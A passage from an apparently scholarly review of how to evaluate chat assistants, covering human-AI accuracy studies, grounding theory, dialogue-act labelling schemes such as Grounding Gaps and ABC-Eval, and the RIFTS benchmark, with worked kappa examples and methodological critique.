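| College mathematics | 28 / 40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 / 46 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 / 79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

The gap remained. In four of the five subjects, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by an average of 25 points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried each question themselves.

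The conversations help to explain the losses. Users typed the question nearly word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 cases in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these cases. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out something essential. The nurse's bare request for a resume had the same problem. A clarifying question might have led to the right answer in some of these conversations, but the experiment didn't test that.

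The narrower gap between the two models also reflects the users' own abilities. On moral scenarios, people scored 72% with Llama and 79% with GPT-4o. But the people in the Llama group scored 79% without any help, so an evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would give Llama credit for its users' knowledge. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o added about 20 points to what people scored alone, and Llama added about 8.

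*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used the same data to estimate each person's ability to work alone and with AI. The two abilities were only moderately correlated (0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone). A study's results may therefore depend on its participants' skill with chatbots as well as their knowledge.

Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which seems to contradict the table. The difference comes from how they scored the model. Their 71% for GPT-4o alone matches its accuracy when it had to reply with a single letter and no working. When it could answer freely, as in a chat, it got about 87% of the 396 questions right, while people using it got about 78%. The free answers are the fairer comparison, so people using GPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4o alone in this experiment.

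Later models have not clearly closed the gap. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices access to several models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Neither result is very reliable, because only ten people worked on these question sets and a few of them found some of the questions online.

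The pattern also predates chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### What a set task controls and what it misses

Setting the task avoids a problem with live testing, where a better model can have a lower success rate because people bring it harder requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A hundred people ask an old model for a routine email, and another hundred ask a new one. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but most of the new model's drafts are excellent and most of the old model's are generic. People who get an excellent draft come back with something harder, such as an email about a worry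 over their team's direction. The new model produces a usable draft for 70% of these hard requests, against 30% for the old model. But in the second round the new model receives 80 hard requests and the old model only 10, so the new model's overall success rate is 72%, against 83% for the old one, and a company that compared those two rates would keep the worse model.

Giving everyone the same emails removes this problem, but then the study can't show that people would trust the better model with harder work, which may be that model's greatest benefit.

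People may also behave differently when the task isn't theirs. Participants in *ChatBench* earned ten cents for each correct answer, while the nurse has a career at stake. Studies can instead let people bring their own tasks. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), 26 students spent two weeks submitting full ChatGPT conversations, along with what they had wanted and whether they got it. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% of the tasks failed. Using people's own tasks is more realistic than giving them a quiz, but the students judged success themselves, and models are harder to compare when the tasks differ.

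Success on questions may not carry over to practical work either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found that access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

The interface also limits the conclusions. In HALIE's quiz and crossword tasks, the system sent the model only the user's latest message. A model that asked a clarifying question would have received the user's answer without the original request, so it had almost no chance to benefit from asking.

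A commercial chatbot can perform differently from its underlying model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat window and through the API, the connection programmers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in the chat window on average. The companies don't disclose exactly which model version answers in the chat window, so Wang and colleagues could match the versions only approximately.

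### The cost, and the question of cause

Chang and colleagues paid each participant $5 for about 25 minutes, which came to at least $3,250 for the main study. That is affordable once, but testing each new model requires new participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun overnight. If each person tries several models, the study needs fewer people but longer sessions. Lee and colleagues calculated that comparing all four models on summaries would have taken each user two hours instead of half an hour.

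A cheaper option is a simulated user, a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. Chang and colleagues trained one on some of their real conversations and tested it on new questions. Before training, the simulated user made too few human mistakes. For conversations with GPT-4o, training raised the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users from 0.41 to 0.63. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front, objected less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. The extra information would badly distort a study of clarifying questions, because a simulated nurse who supplied a full work history in the first message would leave the assistant little to ask.

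Like votes, studies with real users leave open what caused a good result. If researchers assign people to models at random, they can show that one model leads to better results than another, but not which of its habits made the difference. A trace records what came before a good result, but what came before may not have caused it. Riedl and Weidmann, for instance, used language models to score users' prompts for signs that the user was thinking about what the AI knew. People with higher scores did better with AI but not measurably better alone. As the researchers acknowledge, though, a well-specified prompt might get a better reply whether or not its writer had thought about the AI.

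To test whether clarifying questions help, researchers would have to keep the model the same and decide at random when it asks one. They would also need a definition precise enough for two people reading the same conversation to agree on whether it contains a clarifying question.

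## How dialogue acts are defined, labelled and compared with human practice

Act-level evaluation depends on definitions that different readers apply in the same way. Its supporters argue that this is worth the effort because developers can learn from act counts what to change. For example, if an assistant asked no clarifying questions in response to 1,000 vague requests, and human experts asked 30, its developer can find where questions were missing in the transcripts, change the training or the instructions, and count again. A developer who learned only that users prefer a rival's assistant 55 times in 100 would know that something is wrong, but not what it is.

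Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) write in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that researchers had already described how language models fail to establish common ground, but had not measured where or how often this happens in dialogue. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) argue for labelling chatbots' errors one by one, since two chatbots with the same overall rating can have quite different weaknesses.

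### How people establish that they understand each other

Many theories of conversation used to assume that whatever a speaker says automatically becomes part of what both participants know. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, objected that the listener may mishear or misunderstand. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", Bob may think of Diane when Ann means Connie, or may think Connie is leaving her husband when Ann means her job. They would then carry on with different ideas of what they had established.

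Speakers and listeners work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks another how much time off Norman gets. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again and answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". Both can be confident that the question was understood only once the first man lets this answer stand. If the answer had been a monthly salary, they would have needed several more turns to sort out the confusion.

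The standard varies with the purpose. People often repeat a telephone number digit by digit, but a nod is enough for gossip. Zheng and colleagues point out that grounding establishes sufficient understanding but does not ensure that what follows is correct. For example, an assistant can understand the nurse's request for a resume perfectly and still misspell the name of the hospital.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

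- continuing to pay attention;
- going on to a relevant next contribution, such as answering the question;
- acknowledging, as with "uh huh";
- demonstrating understanding, as with a paraphrase;
- repeating the speaker's words exactly.

An act count captures only some of the evidence of understanding in a conversation. Someone who replies "about a hundred miles" when asked how far Huddersfield is from Coventry shows that the question was clear, without a separate act of grounding. In the British conversations that Clark and Schaefer studied, people explicitly acknowledged an answer only 41% of the time (36% face to face and 50% on the telephone) and usually just went on. An assistant that goes straight to a fitting answer therefore also gives evidence of understanding, although it did not check first.

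Clark and Schaefer also expect people to minimise their joint effort, so a carefully worded message needs less checking afterwards. A low count of clarifying questions can therefore reflect either clear requests or a careless assistant.

Traum and Hinkelman (1992), in *Conversation Acts in Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue*, turned this theory into a list of acts that a computer system could plan and recognise. The acts are starting a contribution, continuing it, acknowledging, repairing, asking for a repair, asking for an acknowledgment, and cancelling. Their opening example shows why it matters that one utterance can perform several acts. An interviewer asks a rock star whether notorious events, including biting the head off a bat, had helped his career. The star replies, "Yes. No. No, Bill, I believe my rise to fame was inevitable." His "yes" means only that he has understood the question,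 so a labeller who took it for an answer would record the opposite of his opinion.

### Clarification, follow-up and acknowledgment

From the many acts in this literature, Shaikh and colleagues selected three that an expert uses when listening to someone with a problem. They reasoned that the assistant has to do most of the checking because only users know what they want.

A **clarification** is a question about what an earlier message meant, asked to prevent a misunderstanding. For example, when a student of English says that the leader of the class is like its president or mayor, the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"

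A **follow-up** treats the earlier message as understood and asks for more information. For example, someone is sad because their move to a new position has upset their friends at work, and a supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?"

An **acknowledgment** signals understanding, as with "I see" or "I understand". Shaikh and colleagues count it only if the message has no other purpose.

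Clarifications and follow-ups are easy to confuse because both are usually thought of as questions. Shaikh and colleagues recommend the "O.K." test from *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021), which adapted it from earlier work by Gabsdil. The labeller puts "O.K." in front of the question. If the result sounds odd, the question is probably a clarification, because it makes little sense to accept a message and then ask what it meant.

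Adding "O.K." before a question can show whether it is a clarification or a follow-up. Suppose Lara says that there are only two people in the class, and Matthew asks, "Two people?" The reply "O.K. Two people?" would be strange, so his question is a clarification. If a sergeant reports an accident and the lieutenant asks, "Who is hurt?", the reply "O.K. Who is hurt?" would be natural, so the question is a follow-up.

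Benotti and Blackburn found that the simple test rejects some real clarifications. Someone who has just received directions on a map can say, "O.K. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" The question checks what the directions meant, but the test rejects it because it can follow "O.K.", which may mean only "I heard you". Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace "O.K." with evidence that the listener has carried out the request. The question now counts as a clarification, because it makes no sense as a check on the directions after "O.K., I did it."

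The choice of test changes the label on both questions that Assistant B asked the nurse. "O.K. Which job is the resume for?" sounds fine, so the question is a follow-up under the simple test. "O.K., I've written it. Which job is it for?" sounds absurd, so it is a clarification under the revised test. The label on the question about the nurse's previous work changes in the same way. An evaluator with a narrow definition of clarification would therefore count two follow-ups and no clarifications, while one who includes any question asked to settle what the user wants would count two clarifications. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies separated clarifications from follow-ups in the same way.

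An evaluator can't find every clarification request by searching for question marks, because research cited by Benotti and Blackburn shows that these requests most often take the form of statements. Sometimes even a careful reader needs the next few turns to tell what a request is about. In one of Benotti and Blackburn's examples, a man mentions spunyarn and his listener says, "Spunyarn?" The man takes this as a check on the word and replies, "Spunyarn, yes". The listener then asks, "What's spunyarn?", which shows that the first question was also about the meaning.

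### General schemes and lists of errors

Some schemes try to cover everything people do in conversation. The best known is the international standard for dialogue acts. Its second edition is ISO's *Language resource management* (2020), which ISO confirmed as current in 2026. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2017) describe labelling along nine dimensions in *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard*. Instead of labelling whole turns, labellers mark each stretch of talk that performs a function and record how these stretches are related. This method handles the rock star's "yes" well, but labelling this way takes a lot of work. *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions* (2020) describes a collection labelled under the standard that then had only 15 dialogues in English and 9 in Dutch.

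ABC-Eval, the scheme in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, is less general and more directly useful to a chatbot developer. A labeller answers 16 yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's replies, such as whether the chatbot gets a fact wrong, contradicts its earlier statements, ignores the user or shows empathy. A chatbot that makes a factual error only in the first of three replies gets 1, 0, 0 for that behaviour. Labellers first practise on three prepared conversations, see explanations of their mistakes, and may continue only if they make few errors on the third.

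Finch and colleagues applied the scheme to 400 conversations between students and four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. They also collected ratings of whole conversations, ratings of single turns and side-by-side comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another more on most of the scheme's yes-or-no questions than on most ratings and comparisons. Some of the labels also distinguished the chatbots with less data. With 32 conversations per chatbot, labels for factual errors showed statistically significant differences between all six pairs of chatbots, and labels for follow-ups did so for five pairs. Ratings of a conversation's overall quality and side-by-side comparisons of quality each did so for only one pair.

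This is good evidence for looking at individual turns, but less so for labelling them. When people rated each turn's quality from 1 to 5, their ratings separated four pairs of chatbots, probably in part because rating every turn of a 30-turn conversation provides many more judgments than rating it once at the end. A label that separates chatbots well may also matter little to users. Factual errors poorly predicted how highly the students rated their conversations. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, although they separated only two pairs.

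Labelling one conversation with the final set of ABC-Eval questions took a median of 15.2 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight qualities. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend whole-conversation ratings as a quick measure of overall quality, with behaviour labels added to identify specific strengths and weaknesses.

ABC-Eval also has a label called "follow-up", but it covers replies that explore or elaborate on the user's ideas as well as replies that ask about them. A chatbot that never asks questions could therefore score highly on this label, though it would score zero under the definition in *Grounding Gaps*.

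### One conversation, two possible next turns

How often an assistant uses a dialogue act is hard to interpret without a comparison. If it asks for clarification in 2% of its turns, that could be too often or not often enough. *Grounding Gaps* uses people as the standard and compares them with the model in the same conversations.

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three English-language collections: emotional support, lessons between teachers and learners of English, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. The expert in each conversation is the supporter, teacher or persuader. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a language model the conversation so far and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They then labelled the acts in both the model's message and the expert's real one. They never added the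 model's messages to the conversation, so the model always responded to the original human exchange. Differences in topic or in the other person's behaviour therefore can't explain differences between the model's acts and the expert's.

Two of the researchers labelled a fifth of the human conversations by hand. After they discussed their disagreements, their final agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two labellers who didn't discuss their labels might agree less.

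GPT-4 labelled the dialogue acts for the main comparison. The researchers wrote its instructions using half of the hand-labelled conversations and tested it on the other half. Its macro-average F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines the share of a labeller's finds that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and macro-averaging gives rare acts as much weight as common ones. GPT-4 needed examples to score this well. Without them, its average F1 for clarifications was only 0.40, because it often confused them with follow-ups.

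GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the messages. The experiments date from 2023, so the rates below describe models several generations older than current assistants. The table gives each act's base rate (the share of the expert's turns labelled with it) and the kappa between the human's and the model's use of the act.

| Setting and act | Human | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
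| Emotional support: acknowledgment | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Emotional support: clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Teaching: follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| Teaching: acknowledgment | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| Teaching: clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |
| Persuasion: follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Persuasion: acknowledgment | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| Persuasion: clarification | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

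Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain a grounding act. This is the mean of the reductions they give for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgments (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). Averaging the nine reductions in the table gives about 73%. Both averages give clarifications, which people rarely used, as much weight as follow-ups.

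Each turn has only one label, so the three rates can also be added to give the share of turns with any grounding act. Human supporters used a grounding act in 44% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 12%. The figures are 32% and 18% for teaching, and 15% and 3% for persuasion. The gap is large in every setting but proportionally smallest in teaching, where GPT-3.5's rate is about 44% lower than the human rate, compared with about 73% lower in support and 80% lower in persuasion.

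The researchers also read 160 cases in which a human supporter or other expert had used a grounding act and the model had not, and could sort 82.5% of them into five categories. In the sorted cases, 44% of the missing acts were acknowledgments that showed empathy, 27% were follow-ups seeking more information, and 13% were follow-ups that kept the conversation going. Only about 17% were clarifications that checked an interpretation or resolved an ambiguity. Supporters of act-level evaluation promise developers this kind of detail. The breakdown also shows that the broad term "grounding gap" often referred to a lack of expressed empathy, which matters a good deal to someone in distress but much less to a nurse who needs a resume.

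### Frequency and placement

The base rate measures only how often an act is used, so an assistant can ask as many questions as a human expert and still ask them at the wrong times. To compare when the two use an act, Shaikh and colleagues used kappa again, this time treating the human expert and the model as two raters who each decide, turn by turn, whether to use it.

Suppose that a supporter and a model each write the next message at the same 100 points in a set of conversations, with these results for follow-ups:

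| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Human doesn't ask | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The two make the same choice in 5 + 66 = 71 of the 100 turns. That sounds high, but neither asks very often, so they would often agree by accident. If the model scattered its 11 follow-ups at random, both would be expected to ask in 0.28 × 0.11 = 3.1% of turns, and both would be expected not to in 0.72 × 0.89 = 64.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 67.2%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

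kappa = (0.710 − 0.672) / (1 − 0.672) = 0.12.

The numbers in this example are close to the results for emotional support, where the paper prints kappa as 12.47 because it multiplies the values by 100.

An assistant that asked a follow-up in every turn, or in none, would get a kappa of exactly 0 because it would show no sign of choosing when to ask. The zeros for clarification in the table therefore add nothing to the finding that GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in those settings.

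In the teaching conversations, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups about as often as the teachers did (11.6% against 12.0%), but mostly in different places (kappa of 0.17). An evaluator who looked only at frequency would have missed this difference, so both measures are needed.

However, a low kappa can result from badly timed follow-ups, too few of them, or both. In the worked example, even if all 11 of the model's follow-ups had fallen where the human also asked one, kappa would have been only 0.48, because the model would still have missed 17 of the human's follow-ups. An evaluator should therefore read kappa alongside the base rates.

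A kappa of 1 is also an unreasonable target, because two good supporters may respond differently to the same message. Shaikh and colleagues measured this by giving 50 unfinished support conversations to pairs of people who worked as therapists or counsellors. The pairs reached a kappa of 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure rests on only four clarifications. GPT-3.5's kappa for follow-ups was 0.12, about a third of the pairs' figure. GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, came closer, with follow-ups in 29% of its turns and a kappa of 0.22. The researchers tracked both measures again when they tried to close the gap through prompting and when they studied the effects of training.

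### What the comparison takes for granted

The labellers gave each turn one label, choosing the most relevant when it contained several grounding acts. Traum and Hinkelman's rock star example shows what this can lose. It may also put chatbots at a disadvantage, because they write long messages that do several things. A human supporter's reply of "I know what you mean" counts as an acknowledgment, but a model's "I understand that feeling" may not if a paragraph of advice follows, because an acknowledgment has to be the message's only purpose. The researchers reduced this problem by merging consecutive messages from the same person, so a human who sent "I see" and then some advice was treated like the model. But reply length may still explain part of the gap in acknowledgments, and counting every act in each message would show how much.

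The model writes only the next message and nobody answers it, so a labeller can't use the reply to decide what the message meant, as with "Spunyarn?" The design may also make the model look better than it should, because the conversation it receives already contains the human expert's earlier questions and the answers to them. A model that had led the conversation from the start would have had less information and might have needed to ask more questions.

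All three collections are in English, and Shaikh and colleagues describe their choice of acts as centred on English. If speakers of another language acknowledge one another more often, the human rate will be higher and the gap between the same model and people will appear larger. Habits also vary with the medium. The British speakers acknowledged answers more often on the telephone than face to face, and people typing to a chatbot may differ again.

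**Human practice as the standard.** Some of the human "experts" were not experts. The supporters were paid online workers who had completed a tutorial, and the persuaders were also online workers. They asked for clarification in 0.3% of their turns, which is a poor target for an assistant that receives vague requests. People also adapt to their own limits. Writing a resume takes a person an hour, so it makes sense to ask which job it is for before starting. A model could write one version for a school and another for a hospital in seconds, and the nurse might rather choose between them than answer questions.

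The result also depends on which people serve as the standard. Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025), in *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, applied a similar design to telephone conversations between strangers, using two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Yes-or-no questions made up 27% and 29% of the models' labelled replies, against 18% of people's. The percentages for Mistral are all whole seventeenths, which suggests that they come from a small number of replies. Even so, a model could plausibly ask fewer questions than a counsellor and more than someone chatting on the phone. A developer cannot learn from either comparison how often an assistant should ask questions, because neither measures whether the people on the other end were better off.

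The comparison depends on GPT-4 labelling messages reliably. Its score of 0.89 comes from human messages only, but the study also used it to label GPT-3.5's messages, which tend to be longer. If GPT-4 overlooked questions at the end of long replies, the measured gap would be larger than the real one. The test also contained only 32 clarifications, 25 of them from teaching, and the perfect score for clarifications in persuasion is based on only two examples.

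Labelling errors matter most for rare acts. Suppose that 3 in 100 turns contain a clarification, and that a labelling model finds 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the other turns. It will report a rate of 4.3%, and nearly half of the turns it flags will not contain a clarification. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because more than 97% of the labels would still be correct. An evaluator needs to check a sample of the flagged turns by hand, separately for people and for each model.

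More recently, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to label clarifications, repairs and acceptances in a puzzle task. It cites *Grounding Gaps*, among other studies, as evidence that language models are reliable labellers. However, Shaikh and colleagues had warned that their labelling method might not work on other data, and they never tested it on repairs, though GPT-5.2 may well be better at labelling than GPT-4 was.

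*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that studies of grounding usually give the model the whole history. Some assistants, however, now keep memories between sessions. An assistant that remembers from last week that a user is a nurse has less reason to ask about it today. A labeller who sees only today's conversation could wrongly conclude that the assistant presumed the user's career instead of asking.

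These problems don't eliminate the 2023 gap, and later work has found related weaknesses. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reviews studies in which language models rarely initiated repair and asked for clarification in ways that did not match human patterns. But conversations between two people can only suggest what users of an assistant need. Shaikh and colleagues later turned to logs of people talking to assistants, where users' corrections and repeated requests can also be labelled.

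## What act counts reveal in real chat logs, and the RIFTS benchmark

For *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues labelled English conversations from three sources. WildChat comes from a public website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. Bing Chat was a commercial assistant with millions of users, also built on OpenAI's models. MultiWOZ consists of conversations between two people, one playing a customer with a task such as booking a hotel and the other playing the assistant.

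The filtered data consist of 55,344 conversations from WildChat, 13,100 from Bing Chat and 490 from MultiWOZ. The paper lists exactly two messages per conversation for every source. This is hard to reconcile with its analysis of longer exchanges, so it is unclear how many turns its percentages are based on.

### Three groups of acts

Shaikh and colleagues sort the acts into three groups, according to how well the participants understand each other at that point:

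- Advancing acts treat the previous message as understood. The participant makes the expected next move, acknowledges the message, or follows up on it, as when a user reads a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?"
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. A participant can ask what the other meant. An assistant can also over-respond, which means giving more than the user reasonably asked for. If it supplies a story, a plan and a second example, it has covered several readings of the request without finding out which was right.
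- Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding that has already happened. In a repair, the user corrects it. In a reformulation, the user puts the same request in other words. In a restart, the user leaves the conversation and begins a new one with a corrected or reworded version of the request.

These definitions differ from those in *Grounding Gaps*, which can reverse a result. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 acknowledged far less often than people did, whereas the assistants in the logs acknowledged too much, according to Shaikh and colleagues. The newer study counts an acknowledgment even if the same message also does something else, such as saying "I can help you write a story" and then telling the story.

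GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. To test it, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand, with a kappa of 0.71 after discussion. The model's macro-average F1 against their labels was 0.75. It scored lowest on clarifications and acknowledgments (0.67 for both), and the test contained only seven clarifications and four acknowledgments. A difference of a few percentage points in clarifications is therefore less reliable than the larger differences in the table.

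| Measure | With an AI assistant (WildChat, Bing Chat) | With a human assistant (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| Users' turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistants' turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but they are comparing assistants with users, who have a different role in the conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the AI assistants. The clarification rates are therefore no evidence that AI assistants ask less than a person in the same job would, although someone booking a hotel probably leaves less unsaid than someone who wants a resume. The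 researchers also warn that the tasks differ too much for easy comparison. The gaps in follow-ups and over-responses are much larger, and a difference in tasks is less likely to explain all of them.

Users also had to correct AI assistants more often. Repairs and reformulations together made up 23% of users' turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. The split between repairs and reformulations is less certain, because the paper describes a restart rate of 10.7% as higher than the repair rate, which does not fit the 18% figure for repair. Either the figures for repair and reformulation were swapped, or WildChat's repair rate is well below the average for the two services.

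The restart rate comes from WildChat alone, since only WildChat has user IDs. Among people with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or reformulating a request from the previous 30 minutes. These people had apparently given up on one conversation and tried again, but some may have been reusing a prompt. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that 4,335 of 26,958 sampled WildChat conversations were variants of one widely shared prompt for writing instructions to Midjourney, an image generator. Someone who pastes this prompt five times in half an hour, with a new subject each time, has had no trouble, but a labelling model could mistake the near-identical requests for restarts. WildChat also identifies users by a scrambled version of their network address, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes, so people who share an office network may be counted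 as one user, as in Arena's log.

### When trouble follows trouble

In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn contained an addressing act was 0.12 for the first turn considered and 0.30 for a turn right after another addressing act. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures leading to later ones. If they are right, developers could prevent several misunderstandings by preventing one early on.

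But the same numbers can arise when early failures have no effect on later ones. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 conversations involve easy requests, and users correct the assistant in 5% of their turns. The other 200 involve hard requests, and users correct it in 40% of their turns. In the first turn, users make corrections in 40 easy conversations and 80 hard ones, or 12% of the total. In the next turn, they correct the assistant again in 2 of those 40 and 32 of those 80, or 28% of the 120. Differences in difficulty alone can produce nearly the whole rise, because a request that leads to a first correction is probably a hard one. Differences in how readily users complain would have the same effect.

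An early failure may still do harm, because the wrong answer stays in the text that the model reads before its next reply, and the model may build on it. Researchers could test this by deleting the failed reply in a random half of such conversations and comparing what the model writes next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a related comparison of models' answers to real users' messages with and without the assistant's earlier replies in view. The earlier replies helped most when the user was following up on something and made little difference to new requests, which were 36.4% of user turns. Those averages combine good and bad replies, so a failed reply could still have made later answers worse.

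### What a repair says about the outcome

A repair is fairly good evidence that something went wrong, because the user has to write an extra message to make it. Users also make repairs unprompted, so the evidence doesn't depend on how a survey worded its questions. But a conversation with repairs can still end well. Assistant A, for example, could still produce a good resume after the nurse's corrections.

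The absence of repairs is much weaker evidence that a conversation went well. A user who believes a wrong answer won't correct it, and one who gives up may just close the window. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% had clear signs, and the rest were mixed.

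Part of that 79% arises because the user wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations and so had no chance to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. The models also had to infer what users wanted. Their most common category was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a resolution, but some of these users may have got what they wanted. WildChat has no user ratings to check this against, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies only 1.25% of user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations as positive feedback.

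The same work classifies 31% of user messages as new attempts at an earlier request, with or without feedback. Some of these would probably count as follow-ups under Shaikh and colleagues' scheme, since a user who asks for a longer story may be correcting a disappointing one or enjoying a good one. A log appears to contain more trouble if the labelling instructions treat such requests as corrections.

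Repairs also depend on who is using the assistant. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof had a model rate users' skill with AI. Failures occurred in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Of these failures, 59% were openly visible for the most skilled users and 12% for the least skilled. But the skilled users brought much more complex tasks (3.1 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), and after allowing for complexity and conversation length, their conversations were more likely to succeed. The link between skill and visible failures is partly circular, because the model rated users as skilled partly for questioning and refining the assistant's answers, which also makes failures visible.

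Even so, repairs can increase simply because users bring harder tasks, just as harder requests lowered the better model's success rate in Li's email example.

### Forecasting the user's next move

A labeller can find a misunderstanding only after it has happened. To identify requests where an assistant should ask a question before answering, Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster, a model that reads the user's message and, without seeing the assistant's reply, predicts what the user will do after it.

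The researchers took equal numbers of WildChat examples, about 1,630 each, for four outcomes: the user followed up, fixed a problem, carried on, or ended the conversation. They inserted a marker after each user message to show what came next, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting text. They gave the markers double weight in training so that the model would learn them well. The trained model's forecast for a new message is the probability it assigns to each marker.

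The forecaster's average ROC AUC was 0.61. ROC AUC is the chance that a message which led to a given act gets a higher score for that act than one which did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples but no special training, scored 0.51. The forecaster is better than chance but often wrong, which is expected because what a user does next depends heavily on how good the reply is.

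### How RIFTS works

RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. Shaikh and colleagues trained separate forecasters for the training, validation and test parts. In each part, they kept only requests for which the forecast had been correct and took the 150 with the highest scores in each of four categories. They then removed unsuitable requests, such as those for explicit content. The test part has 578 tasks:

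| Predicted user reaction | Example of a request | Expected act by the assistant | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing | A name for a technical blog, at most five characters long | Follow-up | 148 |
| Addressing | A prediction for a football match | Clarification | 145 |
| Disambiguating | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarification | 146 |
| None of these | Which of two slogans is better | Neither | 139 |

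The expected act thus comes from a prediction of what users did after older OpenAI models had replied. Nobody tested whether a clarifying question would have helped those users. A list of common causes might be a good first answer about tailbone pain. The football request is in the addressing category because such tasks need current information that the models lacked, which a clarifying question would not have supplied. If an assistant searched the web for both teams' recent results and answered, RIFTS would mark it wrong.

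The category for requests that call for no question has a related problem. It contains requests after which users were likely to change the subject or leave, but people do that both when they are satisfied and when they have given up.

To score a model, Shaikh and colleagues have it write one reply to each request. GPT-4o-mini labels the reply, and the model gets a point if the label matches the expected act. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and report an average score of 23%, although their results by category imply nearly 25%. The models' replies matched the expected act on 96% of the tasks that needed no question and 2% of the others.

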